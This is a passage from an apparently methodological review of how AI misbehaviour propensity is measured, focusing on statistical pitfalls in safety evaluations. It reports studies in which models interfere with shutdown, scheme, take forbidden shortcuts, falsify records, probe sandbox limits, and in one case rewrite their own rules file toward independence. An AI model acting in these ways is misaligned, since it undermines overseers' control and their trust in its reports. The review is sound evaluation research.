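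A newly trained model that interferes less with shutdown may care less about its survival, or it may have become more reluctant to disrupt any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the threat does not look like a shutdown. Comparing runs where interference would save the model with runs where it would achieve nothing could also help distinguish the two explanations.

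*Propensity Inference* varied whether the unsanctioned action would work and found that this made little difference. That is some evidence against the idea that these models were calculating consequences. However, the models may have missed the cues, which were often as subtle as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later anyway, whereas some goal conflicts took up several paragraphs.

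Relative effects cannot replace rates altogether, since the amount of harm still depends on the starting rate.

### Circular analysis and tuned environments

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of the environments, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to draw conclusions about it.

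For example, suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat to the model, and the true rate of bad behavior is 2% in every one. With 50 runs each, the worst version will typically show about three cases of bad behavior, or 6%. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and gets about 2%. The threat appears to have tripled the rate, but it had no effect, and the first figure was high partly by luck.

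Circular analysis can also produce a false interaction. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a researcher who finds no overall change in a group of neurons, then sorts them by their activity before the treatment. The neurons that started low appear to become more active, unlike those that started high, so the treatment seems to affect the two groups differently. An evaluator would have the same problem if they ranked models by their measured rates in one context, then reused those rates to study the models' response to another. The models that looked safest at first would tend to look worse in the second context, and those that looked most dangerous would tend to look better.

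To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision of a scenario on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so a revision had to raise the rate in general, not only in the threatening version. The protection is incomplete because they more often drew combinations they expected to be dangerous. For example, goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so the tuning may have favored versions that worked well with a conflict, which would exaggerate the conflict's effect. The researchers consider this a minor problem.

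Random testing doesn't make the environments typical. The researchers kept revising them because they produced the behavior, and some models recognized them as tests. The effects might be weaker or different in ordinary use.

Rates are much lower in more realistic experiments. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven routine computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. Each task had eight versions, most of which differed from another version in only one respect, and every model ran every version three times. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the baseline version. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

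Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86 cases, which occurred in 17% of their runs and 2% of the other eight models' runs. Although the design is fully crossed, the other eight models produced too few cases to show much about whether blocking the official procedure affects all models equally.

According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) also found little scheming in realistic settings, but prompts that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative had a large effect. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) similarly saw no unprompted scheming by Gemini models working on code inside Google, but the models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged agency or supplied a hidden goal. Context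 therefore still affects scheming in realistic settings, but there are far fewer cases from which to estimate its effect.

A newer experiment also found an effect of a blocked path. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. In one task, a model could use a normal tool or a risky one that the prompt warned against. When the normal tool failed permanently rather than only making the model wait, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario and fell in none.

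Statements about what was at stake had no consistent effect. A statement that mentioned a preferred outcome raised the rate of false records from 37.5% to 45.3% in a scenario about medical claims, but lowered it from 88.7% to 81.5% in a scenario about album sales. So the consistent effect of goals in *Propensity Inference* may depend on the scenario and on how the prompt expresses the goals.

### Graded contexts

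Most of these comparisons have only two conditions, so they show the difference between two points but not the shape of the reaction norm. A graded design varies one feature in several steps, as Woltereck did with the amount of food he gave his water fleas.

Libert and colleagues raised the stakes of three dilemmas in five steps. They wrote five paraphrases of each step and ran each of nine models 100 times per paraphrase. In one dilemma, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The extra price rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. The rates for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose to the fourth step, then more often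 at the fifth. Testing only the lowest and highest prices would have missed that reversal.

To detect such reversals, they calculate monotonicity, which compares the net change N between the first and last steps with the total movement T between neighboring steps. Without the correction for noise, monotonicity is N/T. For invented rates of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 40%, N is 50 points and T is 30 + 30 + 20 + 30 = 110 points, so monotonicity is 0.45. A curve that only rises or only falls scores 1, but a flat curve does too, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model responded to the stakes. Only five of the 27 curves scored below 0.9.

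The direction of the response also depended on the model. In a dilemma about how openly to answer a customer's question on data privacy, most curves were fairly flat, but Llama became less open as the data became more sensitive. The curves average over paraphrases, so a smooth curve can hide large differences between wordings. In one case, the rates for different wordings of the same step were 99 points apart.

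These dilemmas have two defensible answers, so the curves measure responsiveness rather than safety. A separate experiment by Libert and colleagues, on older models, comes closer to measuring safety. It varied sampling temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in a simulation of illegal insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Mistral Small 3.2 broke them in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the temperature, while GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to zero. Testing only at temperature 0 would have shown little difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.

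Stronger pressure does not always have a stronger effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a user expresses disagreement with the model's moral judgment at one of three levels of confidence. The effect on GPT-5 mini was greatest at the middle level. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect fell with each increase in confidence, and only Claude Sonnet 5 showed a clear rise with both increases. If a test used only one level, its ranking of these models would depend partly on which level it used.

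*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a more regular pattern in older models. As pressures such as lack of time or resources increased, agents chose harmful tools more often, but the rate rose faster in some models than in others. However, the safe tool always returned an error, so the pressure acted on models whose safe option was already blocked. Qi and colleagues adapted several of these pressures and found that behavior mostly changed little, even with a blocked path. But they applied each pressure as a single passage added to the first instruction and had at most six runs on each side of a comparison, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

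### Floors and ceilings

If a model's rate of a behavior stays flat as the context varies, the context may have no influence on the model, or the rate may already be too close to 0% or 100% to move further. When other models do respond to the context, either case looks like an interaction between model and context in a table of rates.

Suppose a change of context multiplies the odds of an unsafe action by about 7.4 in two models. The first model's rate of unsafe actions rises from 20% to 65%. The second model's rate rises from 0.01% to 0.07%, so 50 runs in each context will almost certainly show no unsafe actions. The second model will then appear unaffected, even though its odds rose by the same factor. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because an observed rate of zero has no finite log-odds. The same problem occurs near 100%, where it is called a ceiling effect.

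In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), two small open-weight models read 50 posts about office and remote work and then recommended a company policy. When the selection of posts favored the office, Llama 3.2-3B changed its recommendation from remote-first to hybrid in 34 of 50 decisions. Gemma 4-e4b recommended hybrid in all 300 trials, regardless of which posts it read or their order.

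The interaction is real when measured in percentage points. Gemma changed its answer in none of 50 decisions, so its true rate of switching could be as high as about 6%, which is still far below Llama's 68%. The posts may still have affected Gemma's preference. It had also recommended hybrid 50 times out of 50 without any posts, so its preference may have been so strong that the posts shifted it without changing the answer, and a choice between three policies can't show such a shift. Usman calls models like this "saturated".

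Llama's recommendation was remote-first even when the posts were balanced. The scale had no option beyond that, so posts favoring remote work could not move the recommendation further. An earlier version of the study had concluded that evidence works better against a model's default than in its favor, but Usman withdrew that claim after measuring the defaults.

A model that seems fixed on one question may also shift on another. In a later part of the study, the selection of posts barely affected LFM2.5-8B's choice of where employees should work, but it moved the model's choice of how to assess their performance by an average of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 2. Testing several decisions, and measuring each model's default first, makes it easier to spot cases where a lack of response means little.

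Floor effects are common in safety experiments because models rarely misbehave. When Qi and colleagues gave models an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts, the rate of false records rose in 18 of 35 combinations of model and scenario. Nearly all the other 17 had no false records with or without the rule, so they don't show that these models would resist it in other scenarios. In *Propensity Inference*, 74 of the 253 model–environment pairs had no unsanctioned behavior at all. GPT-5 showed it in only one of the 11 environments, so there is little basis for estimating how it responds to goals or threats.

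More runs help when the true rate is low but not negligible. Otherwise, an evaluator needs harder scenarios in which the rate can change, but choosing them after seeing the results brings back the risk of circular analysis. A graded design can reduce this risk if the evaluator fixes the steps in advance and makes the range wide enough that most models show an intermediate rate at some step.

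## Elicited preferences, ratings and written text

Floor effects are less of a problem in studies of preferences and ratings, because a model that has to pick one of two options gives a usable answer nearly every time. Researchers can therefore collect millions of answers and estimate interactions that they could not detect in data on rare unsafe actions. But a stated preference is further removed from the behavior that matters for safety.

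### Preferences in five writing contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between two countries or two outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, "neutral" context contained only the question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all older than today's leading models. Together they made over 1.2 million choices.

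In the country experiment, each model compared every pair of 15 countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed. For Llama-3.3-70B, 22 of these 60 tests (37%) were significant. When the researchers reworded the instructions, 3 of 30 tests (10%) were significant, and when they changed the sampling temperature, 8 of 150 (5%) were.

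At the 5% threshold used here, about one test in twenty is significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The 10% figure may understate the effect of wording. In another test, which compared the ranks of individual countries, rewording changed 34% of the combinations of country and question, while context changed 76%. Context therefore had the larger influence, but the size of the gap depends on the test, and the experiment tried only one alternative wording.

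The outcome experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death in South Asia, receiving $10,000, saving 100 dolphins and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. Trhlik and colleagues turned the choices into utilities with a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's utility, σ is the noise in judging it, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. "No change" has a utility of zero. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities. For example, if preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the rate is 2.

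For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any of the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This is an average across models, whose ratios ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude. Because it compares the two extremes, adding contexts can raise it but not lower it. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Exchange rates are also unstable when a utility is close to zero. If a minor outcome's utility moves from 0.05 to 0.10, every exchange rate against it doubles or halves.

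The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context. Closer comparisons were less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

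Outcomes moved by almost the same average distance in Claude (2.6 places) and Llama-3.1-8B (2.7 places). But Claude had the largest number of significant changes of any model (33% of tests) and Llama the smallest (12%), probably because Llama's answers were noisier. The number of significant results therefore depends on the precision of the measurements as well as the size of the changes.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a context changes a model's preferences or only its estimate of what the user wants to publish. The difference may not matter much to someone who relies on the resulting article. It matters more for predicting what the same model would do as an agent, when it may have no audience to write for.

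### Reordering countries and reordering models

These experiments show that one model can rank countries or outcomes differently in different contexts, which is different from a change in how the models rank relative to one another. If every model prefers Japan in a news article and Brazil in a vlog, each model reverses its ranking of the two countries, but there is no model-by-context interaction because all the models respond in the same way.

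All five models shared a context effect on subjective questions. Compared with their own averages, they moved toward countries of the Global South in vlogs and toward the Global North in the neutral context. Averaged over the contexts, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the Global South on these questions, which is a difference between models. There are also signs of interaction, since Claude's ranking of gains and debts correlated at only 0.60 between its two most different contexts, compared with 0.99 for Llama-3.3-70B. The published data would allow a full analysis that splits the choices by model, context and country together, but the reported tests cover each model separately.

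Only an exploratory experiment in the appendix ranks the models against each other. Nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in the same five contexts, with 500 texts for each combination of model and context. Automatic classifiers scored each text for six emotions and five personality traits, and the researchers subtracted the score of a GPT-5.2 reference text on the same topic. They then averaged the scores for each of the 45 combinations and split the variance of these averages for each trait. On average, models accounted for 40% of the variance, contexts for 40% and the interaction for 20%.

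The shares behind these averages varied widely between traits. The model share ranged from 9% for fear and joy to 69% for disgust, the context share from 5% for agreeableness to 72% for fear, and the interaction share from 9% for surprise to 41% for anger. The interaction share also includes any noise left in the cell averages. If the figures are shares of the sum of squares, as is usual for such a table, the average split would correspond to variance components of roughly 34% for model, 41% for context and 25% for interaction.

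The order of the models was partly stable across contexts. Kendall's W, which measures how well the contexts agree on that order, averaged 0.66, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts. Unrelated rankings in five contexts would give a W of 0.2 on average. The order was most stable for surprise (W = 0.90) and least stable for fear (0.36). A model's rank clearly differed between two contexts in 131 of the 990 possible comparisons.

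Claude had the smallest average range of ranks among the nine models, although it had appeared the most sensitive to context in the choice experiments. These results are compatible because Claude's ranking of countries can change a lot between contexts while its own rank among the models, for example on how angry its texts sound, stays about the same.

### Large shares of a very small variance

The 40–40–20 split doesn't measure how much the texts differed. Trhlik and colleagues warn that the differences were mostly tiny, with a median of 0.3 percentage points on the classifiers' scales. This median is the distance from GPT-5.2's reference text, not between two models, but the ranges of the cell averages for the personality traits are also small.

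| Trait | Model share (%) | Context share (%) | Interaction share (%) | Kendall's W | Range over all 45 cells (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 50 | 31 | 19 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Extraversion | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| Agreeableness | 65 | 5 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Openness | 37 | 49 | 14 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42 | 43 | 14 | 0.72 | 1.6 |

For conscientiousness, the model accounts for half of the variance, and the order of models is quite stable. But all 45 averages lie within 0.2 points of each other, so their standard deviation is at most 0.1 points. Since the model accounts for half of that variance, the standard deviation between models is at most 0.07 points, which no reader of the texts would notice.

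Variance shares don't show how large the differences are, as the earlier worked example illustrates. If we make every unsafe-action rate 200 times closer to the 30% average, the nine rates run from 29.9% to 30.1% instead of from 10% to 50%, but the shares of models, contexts and interaction stay the same. Anyone who publishes variance shares should therefore also give the standard deviations in the original units.

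A small range doesn't prove that the texts were alike, because a classifier that gives almost every text the same score would also produce one. Trhlik and colleagues treat the calibration of the classifiers as an open question and consider the evidence from the choice experiments stronger because the differences there were large.

The table also shows that a smaller interaction share need not mean a more stable order of models. Extraversion has a lower interaction share than agreeableness but also a lower W. One model had the highest extraversion score in all five contexts. If it scored far above the other eight, it could account for much of the model share while those eight had similar scores and often changed rank between contexts.

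### The person–situation debate

The idea that individuality can lie in an interaction comes from a long dispute in psychology. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that people's behavior in one situation poorly predicts their behavior in another, with correlations rarely above 0.3 or 0.4. Many psychologists took this as an attack on the concept of personality traits.

Defenders of traits replied that averages over many situations are much more reliable than single observations. If behavior in any two situations correlates at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* situations:

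*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.3 and 20 situations, the reliability is 0.90. The worked example's generalizability coefficient rises from 0.40 with one context to 0.67 with three, by the same formula.

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) accepted that such averages are useful but objected that they discard potentially valuable information. One child may become aggressive when other children tease him, and another when an adult warns him. When these "if–then" patterns are stable, they are part of each child's personality, but averaging over situations treats them as error.

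The main evidence came from a study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright at a summer camp. Over six weeks, observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded, among other things, how often each child became verbally aggressive in five situations: when a peer teased or provoked the child, when a peer approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child.

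The researchers standardized the scores within each situation, which removes the context effects. They then divided the occasions into two sets, drew a profile over the five situations from each set, and correlated the two profiles. A child's overall level of aggression does not affect this correlation, so it depends only on the interaction and noise. If the profiles were only noise, the correlations would average zero. Mischel and Shoda show one child with a correlation of 0.89 and another with 0.49. With only five situations, 0.49 could easily arise by chance in a single child, so the conclusion depends on the average over all the children.

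Two individuals with the same average can also behave differently across situations. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the camp data, shows two children who were similarly aggressive overall but in different situations. In the terms used for AI models, the children differ only in their interactions with context. An evaluator could look for such differences between models by running a crossed experiment twice, removing the context effects, and correlating each model's two profiles.

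Psychologists have found interactions of this kind in many human traits, starting with studies of anxiety in the early 1960s. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews 22 samples in which people rated how anxious they would feel in particular situations, such as giving a speech. The person-by-situation interaction accounted for 17% of the variance, the person for 8% and the situation for 7%. In one set of studies on five broad personality traits, each of the three accounted for about 12%. In judgments of how supportive other people are, the interaction reached 62%.

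Psychologists also often report how much behavior varies within a person, a broader quantity. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variance in how they express the main personality traits. The other 60% to 80% includes noise and changes that a situation produces in everyone, so not all of it reflects individual reactions. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) makes a similar point about a study of Reddit posts, in which 72% to 74% of the variance was within persons but included measurement noise.

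Lakey also complains that researchers keep finding large interactions but make little progress in explaining them. The camp study made explanation easier by defining situations through features such as teasing or praise. An activity such as woodworking may include all of these, so a child's behavior there is less useful for predicting behavior in other activities. AI contexts such as "news article" have a similar weakness, because they change the audience, tone and point of view at once.

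### Words in place of situations

Kriegmair and Wulff took from this research the idea that individuality is an interaction, but they used words instead of situations. They call the model-by-word interaction "machine individuality". It accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance in their 74.9 million ratings. A model's general tendency to give high ratings does not count as individuality because it is only a response style, like a person's habit of agreeing with every statement in a questionnaire.

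They also checked whether a model's unusual ratings on one scale are related to its unusual ratings on others. For each model, they predicted the words' interaction values on one scale from those on the other 13, then repeated the prediction using the same 13 scales from each of the other models. On average, a model's own interaction values explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as another model's, depending on the model. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49, because all models largely agree on what words mean.

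So each model's interaction pattern carries over from one scale to another. The ratio does not show how accurate the predictions are, because explaining 3% of the variance instead of 1% would also give a ratio of 3. The pattern may also have a mundane cause. If one model takes "bat" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean sports equipment, their ratings will differ on several scales.

With over 100,000 words as contexts, the estimated interaction depends much less on the choice of contexts than it would in an experiment with three scaffolds or five writing tasks. But there are only ten models, so the results are weaker evidence about language models in general.

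The components also change in meaning. Differences between words, shared by all models, made up 32.1% of the variance. In a safety experiment this would be the context effect, but here it mostly reflects agreement among models about vocabulary, for example that an explosion is more exciting than a pillow. The instructions, tools and user stayed the same.

Ratings also differ from actions, so two models might disagree about how strongly the word "poison" relates to morality but respond identically to a request for help with a poisoning. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that ratings of such a broad vocabulary show how a model would evaluate almost any situation. But they leave open whether the differences between models persist when words appear in context and predict other behavior. Until someone tests this, the similarity between their 16.9% and Lakey's 17% for human anxiety is best regarded as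 a coincidence.

### Repeatable answers and stable personalities

Questionnaire studies use situations closer to those that psychologists study. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard personality test before and after describing a situation to them. The situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as divorce or losing a job. The study covered four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini. All of these are well behind current systems.

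Yu and colleagues report the reliability of a single test for five of the six systems. It fell in every one of them when the prompt described a situation:

| System | Without a situation | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |

These figures measure repeatability, so they are not model shares. A system could give perfectly repeatable answers in a bar and completely different, equally repeatable answers at work. AutoGen comes close to this. It had the highest reliability of the five systems given a situation, yet its conscientiousness score reportedly fell by nearly 20 points in several places, on a scale with a maximum of 60. GPT-4o-mini without the framework lost only about 2 points. Both used the same weights, so the difference must come from the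 software around them.

The reliability figures may also be too high, because the researchers automatically repeated any test whose averaged reliability was below 0.8. The sizes of the personality changes are even less certain. According to the text, Gemini became more open in all six places, by up to 10 points, but the results table shows a small decrease in each. The researchers also told the models to immerse themselves in the situation and that it might influence their reactions, so some of the change may be compliance with that instruction.

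Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided such an instruction. They drew on the situationist side of the debate, including experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. Before a moral question, they inserted an irrelevant short story or picture that was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story describing a foul smell.

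In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action was on average 30 percentage points lower after an unpleasant story than with no story. But unpleasant stories lowered this probability by no more than 9 points in any model when compared with neutral stories. So at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from putting any story before the question.

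The content of the story mattered much more in another test, where the models judged other people's everyday actions. Unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than neutral stories did. With longer dilemmas from Reddit, the stories still changed the verdicts, but often in different directions for different models, so averaging over the models would hide part of the effect. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models in these text experiments had three or four billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected.

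## Agents in simulated economies and workplaces

Questionnaires and writing tasks specify what kind of output the model should give. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) instead gave agents a folder of public-service records, often with no task. The folders held working documents for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalog and a town's waterway monitoring. Each contained problems that a careful employee would notice, such as reviews without a decision or gaps in the data.

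Ten models each ran 15 times in each scenario under each of four prompts, for 2,400 runs. Three prompts were open-ended (one was "Do what you want."), and the fourth asked for a short summary file. For comparison, the same models ran 1,000 times with the same prompts in a sandbox without domain records. All ten models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are small or well behind today's leading ones.

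Agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. With the open prompts, they read the records in 96.9% of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half. The records themselves hardly changed average output. With the open prompts, agents in the sandbox produced something in 16.0% of runs, close to the 18.7% above.

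No colleague replied and no new file arrived, so nothing in these folders changed unless the agent changed it. A report written at turn 30 therefore could not be a response to a message from turn 29. In a live office, an evaluator could not easily distinguish a model that acts on its own initiative from one that reacts to events, and two models would soon face different events. However, agents that act mainly in response to events will look passive in this setup. The scenarios also had more files than the sandbox, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the records' content from the effect of having more to read.

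### Which rankings carried over

The table gives the percentage of open-ended runs in which each model produced something.

| Model | Sandbox | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Six others | 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 4.4 |

Kozachek and Srivastava used a permutation test to check whether these changes were larger than chance would produce. For each model, the test pools the runs from both environments, shuffles the labels "sandbox" and "scenario" among them, and recalculates the difference between the two rates. If the environment made no difference, the real labels should give about the same result as shuffled ones. The real labels gave an average absolute difference of 7.5 points across models, while 95% of the 10,000 shuffles gave 3.6 points or less.

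The test would also detect an equal shift in every model, so it does not establish an interaction by itself. But Claude and Qwen rose while Llama and Apertus fell, and the overall average rose by less than 3 points, so most of the change came from the interaction.

Even so, the order of the models was fairly stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79 between the two environments. When the researchers repeated one prompt in one scenario, the correlation between the two batches was only slightly higher, at 0.85, although the repeat had just 15 runs per model and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4. The sandbox also had a floor effect, because six of the ten models produced nothing there and tied for last place, including Qwen, which came fourth in the scenarios.

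In a two-way analysis of the production rates, models account for 94% of the variance, and interaction plus a little noise accounts for the other 6%. Much of the model share is due to Apertus, which produced something in nearly every run. Without Apertus, the model share falls to 74% and the interaction share rises to 25%.

The ranking of models by how often they read the records did not carry over between the sandbox and the scenarios, with a correlation of only 0.19. Reading in the sandbox meant opening either of two files, while the scenarios offered nine to eleven. Most models' reading rates in the scenarios must also have been close to 100%, so tiny differences decided their order. Near-ties don't fully explain the low correlation, however, because reading rates changed by 10.3 points on average, compared with at most 3.1 in 95% of the shuffles. With ten models, the rough 95% intervals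 are 0.3 to 0.95 for the production correlation and −0.5 to 0.7 for the reading correlation, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

Calling a model "stable across contexts" without naming the behavior and the contexts is therefore unsafe. A test in the sandbox would have given a reasonable idea of which models produce the most, but almost no idea of which ones consult the records first.

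The production ranking does not identify the best model either. Apertus wrote only boilerplate in 52% of its open-ended scenario runs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote files that agreed with the records more often than any other model (37% of runs), but it also wrote nearly all the files that contradicted them. The researchers' university chose Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, to give admissions advice because none of its files contained errors or boilerplate.

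### Boundary probing

Kozachek and Srivastava also counted boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment. Most cases were harmless, such as reasoning about why the software had blocked an import, and few were attempts to escape. Probing fell by about 60%, from 0.87 turns per run in the sandbox to 0.34 in the scenarios. The drop remained when they excluded Apertus and also Gemma-3-12B, whose sandbox runs were full of formatting errors.

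One possible explanation is that agents with more to read had fewer turns left for anything else. Runs were limited to 50 turns, and agents spent about four more turns re-reading files when domain records were present. Rephrasing two of the open prompts also lowered one model's rate in the sandbox from around three probing turns per run to almost none. In the budget scenario, rephrasing raised Llama's rate from 0.13 to between 0.6 and 1.0. The 60% therefore applies to the original prompts. A low rate in a folder full of records is also poor evidence of how an agent will behave in a nearly empty one.

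### The Four Shell Model

The Four Shell Model, which Jeong presents in *Model Medicine*, borrows most explicitly from genetics. It has a core and surrounding layers, or "shells". Jeong compares the core to DNA and argues that the fit between core and shells predicts behavior better than either does alone, which is a claim about interaction.

The evidence comes from a survival game described on the project's page, *Agora-12*. Twelve agents start with 100 units of energy and have 50 turns to trade, talk, rest or move between a market, a plaza and alleys. Jeong's team ran the game 60 times with EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all far behind current models.

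Jeong compared survival rates across four models and two languages, English and Korean. Survival differed significantly between models (F = 9.20, p = 0.00005) but not between languages on average (p = 0.235), and the interaction was significant (F = 2.99, p = 0.039). The p-values are consistent with an analysis that used one survival rate for each of the 60 runs. If the runs were spread evenly across models and languages, model accounts for about 31% of the sum of squares, the interaction for 10% and language for less than 2%.

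This is modest evidence for one interaction in one game, since it comes from four models and the p-value is just below 0.05. Language also may not have caused the interaction. According to the project's *Research Log* (2026), the first runs showed a dramatic difference between the languages, but the team then noticed that the English prompt contained more advice on how to survive. The entry predates the main EXAONE and Mistral runs by two days, but Jeong does not say whether the team had corrected the prompts by then. If it hadn't, the interaction may reflect differences in how the models used the extra advice.

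*Model Medicine* also states that initial placement explained up to 49.5% of behavioral variance, but that number appears to be a survival rate. On the project's map, *The Agora*, 49.5% of the agents that started in the market survived, compared with about 31% in the alleys and 6.9% in the plaza. Each area had four agents, so these rates imply that starting position accounted for about 15% of the variance in whether a single agent survived. The rates also can't cover all 60 runs, because they average 29%, and even Mistral, the model with the lowest survival rate, reached 36%.

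A sensitivity index has a similar problem. Jeong defines it as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates under different personas, so it can't exceed 100 percentage points. Mistral survived in 95% of cases as a citizen and 15% as a merchant, a difference of 80 points, but its index is 950. Jeong may have divided the best rate by the worst instead. A best rate of 95% and a worst rate of 0.1% would give 950, and this ratio grows without limit as the worst rate approaches zero. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) repeats the 950 and lists an experiment crossing models with instructions as future work.

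The persona experiment offers better evidence of interaction than the index does, because the team swapped personas while controlling for starting position. EXAONE survived in 55% of cases as a citizen and 20% as a merchant. Mistral survived far more often than EXAONE as a citizen and slightly less often as a merchant, but both models did much better as citizens. The fit between model and persona may therefore matter, but the persona itself mattered much more. In a two-way analysis of the four survival rates, persona accounts for 80% of the sum of squares, interaction for 12% and model for 7%.

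Jeong now treats the simulation's data like a medical case report, useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for validating a diagnostic tool.

*Model Medicine* also describes an agent outside the simulation that could edit the file defining its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes, mostly toward more independence. This is a single case, but it shows a problem for any crossed design. If an agent writes part of its own instructions, the model partly determines its later context, and two models that start in the same context will end up in different ones.

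### One agent or a team

In a group, the other agents are part of each agent's context. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in the other they built a news recommender. Each task paired a safety goal with a business goal, such as catching 95% of sepsis cases while keeping costs low, and no solution could meet both.

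The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second. The table shows how many points the score changed when a team replaced the single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59.5 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −35.7 | −16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −34.8 | −12.0 |
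| Claude Opus 4.1 | −4.7 | −14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.9 | −13.8 |

Teams did worse in all ten comparisons, so there is a context effect in both tasks. In the sepsis task, the size of the effect varied widely between models, from 1 to 60 points. With about 30 runs per cell, the standard error of each gap is around 7 points, much too small to explain that range. In the recommender task, four of the five gaps are within 5 points of each other, and Mythos Preview is the only outlier. The model with the largest gap in one task had the smallest in the other.

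Srinivasan and colleagues also tried changes to the team, such as a group chat or a programmer responsible for safety. In the sepsis task, the model explained 5% of the variance between runs and the set-up explained 16%. In the recommender task, the model explained 24% and the set-up 6%. These figures leave the interaction between model and set-up in the residual, but it was large in the sepsis task, where its sum of squares, calculated from the published results for each model, is about four fifths of that for the set-ups. For example, the safety lead raised the team's score by 79 points with Mythos Preview and made no difference with Opus 4.1.

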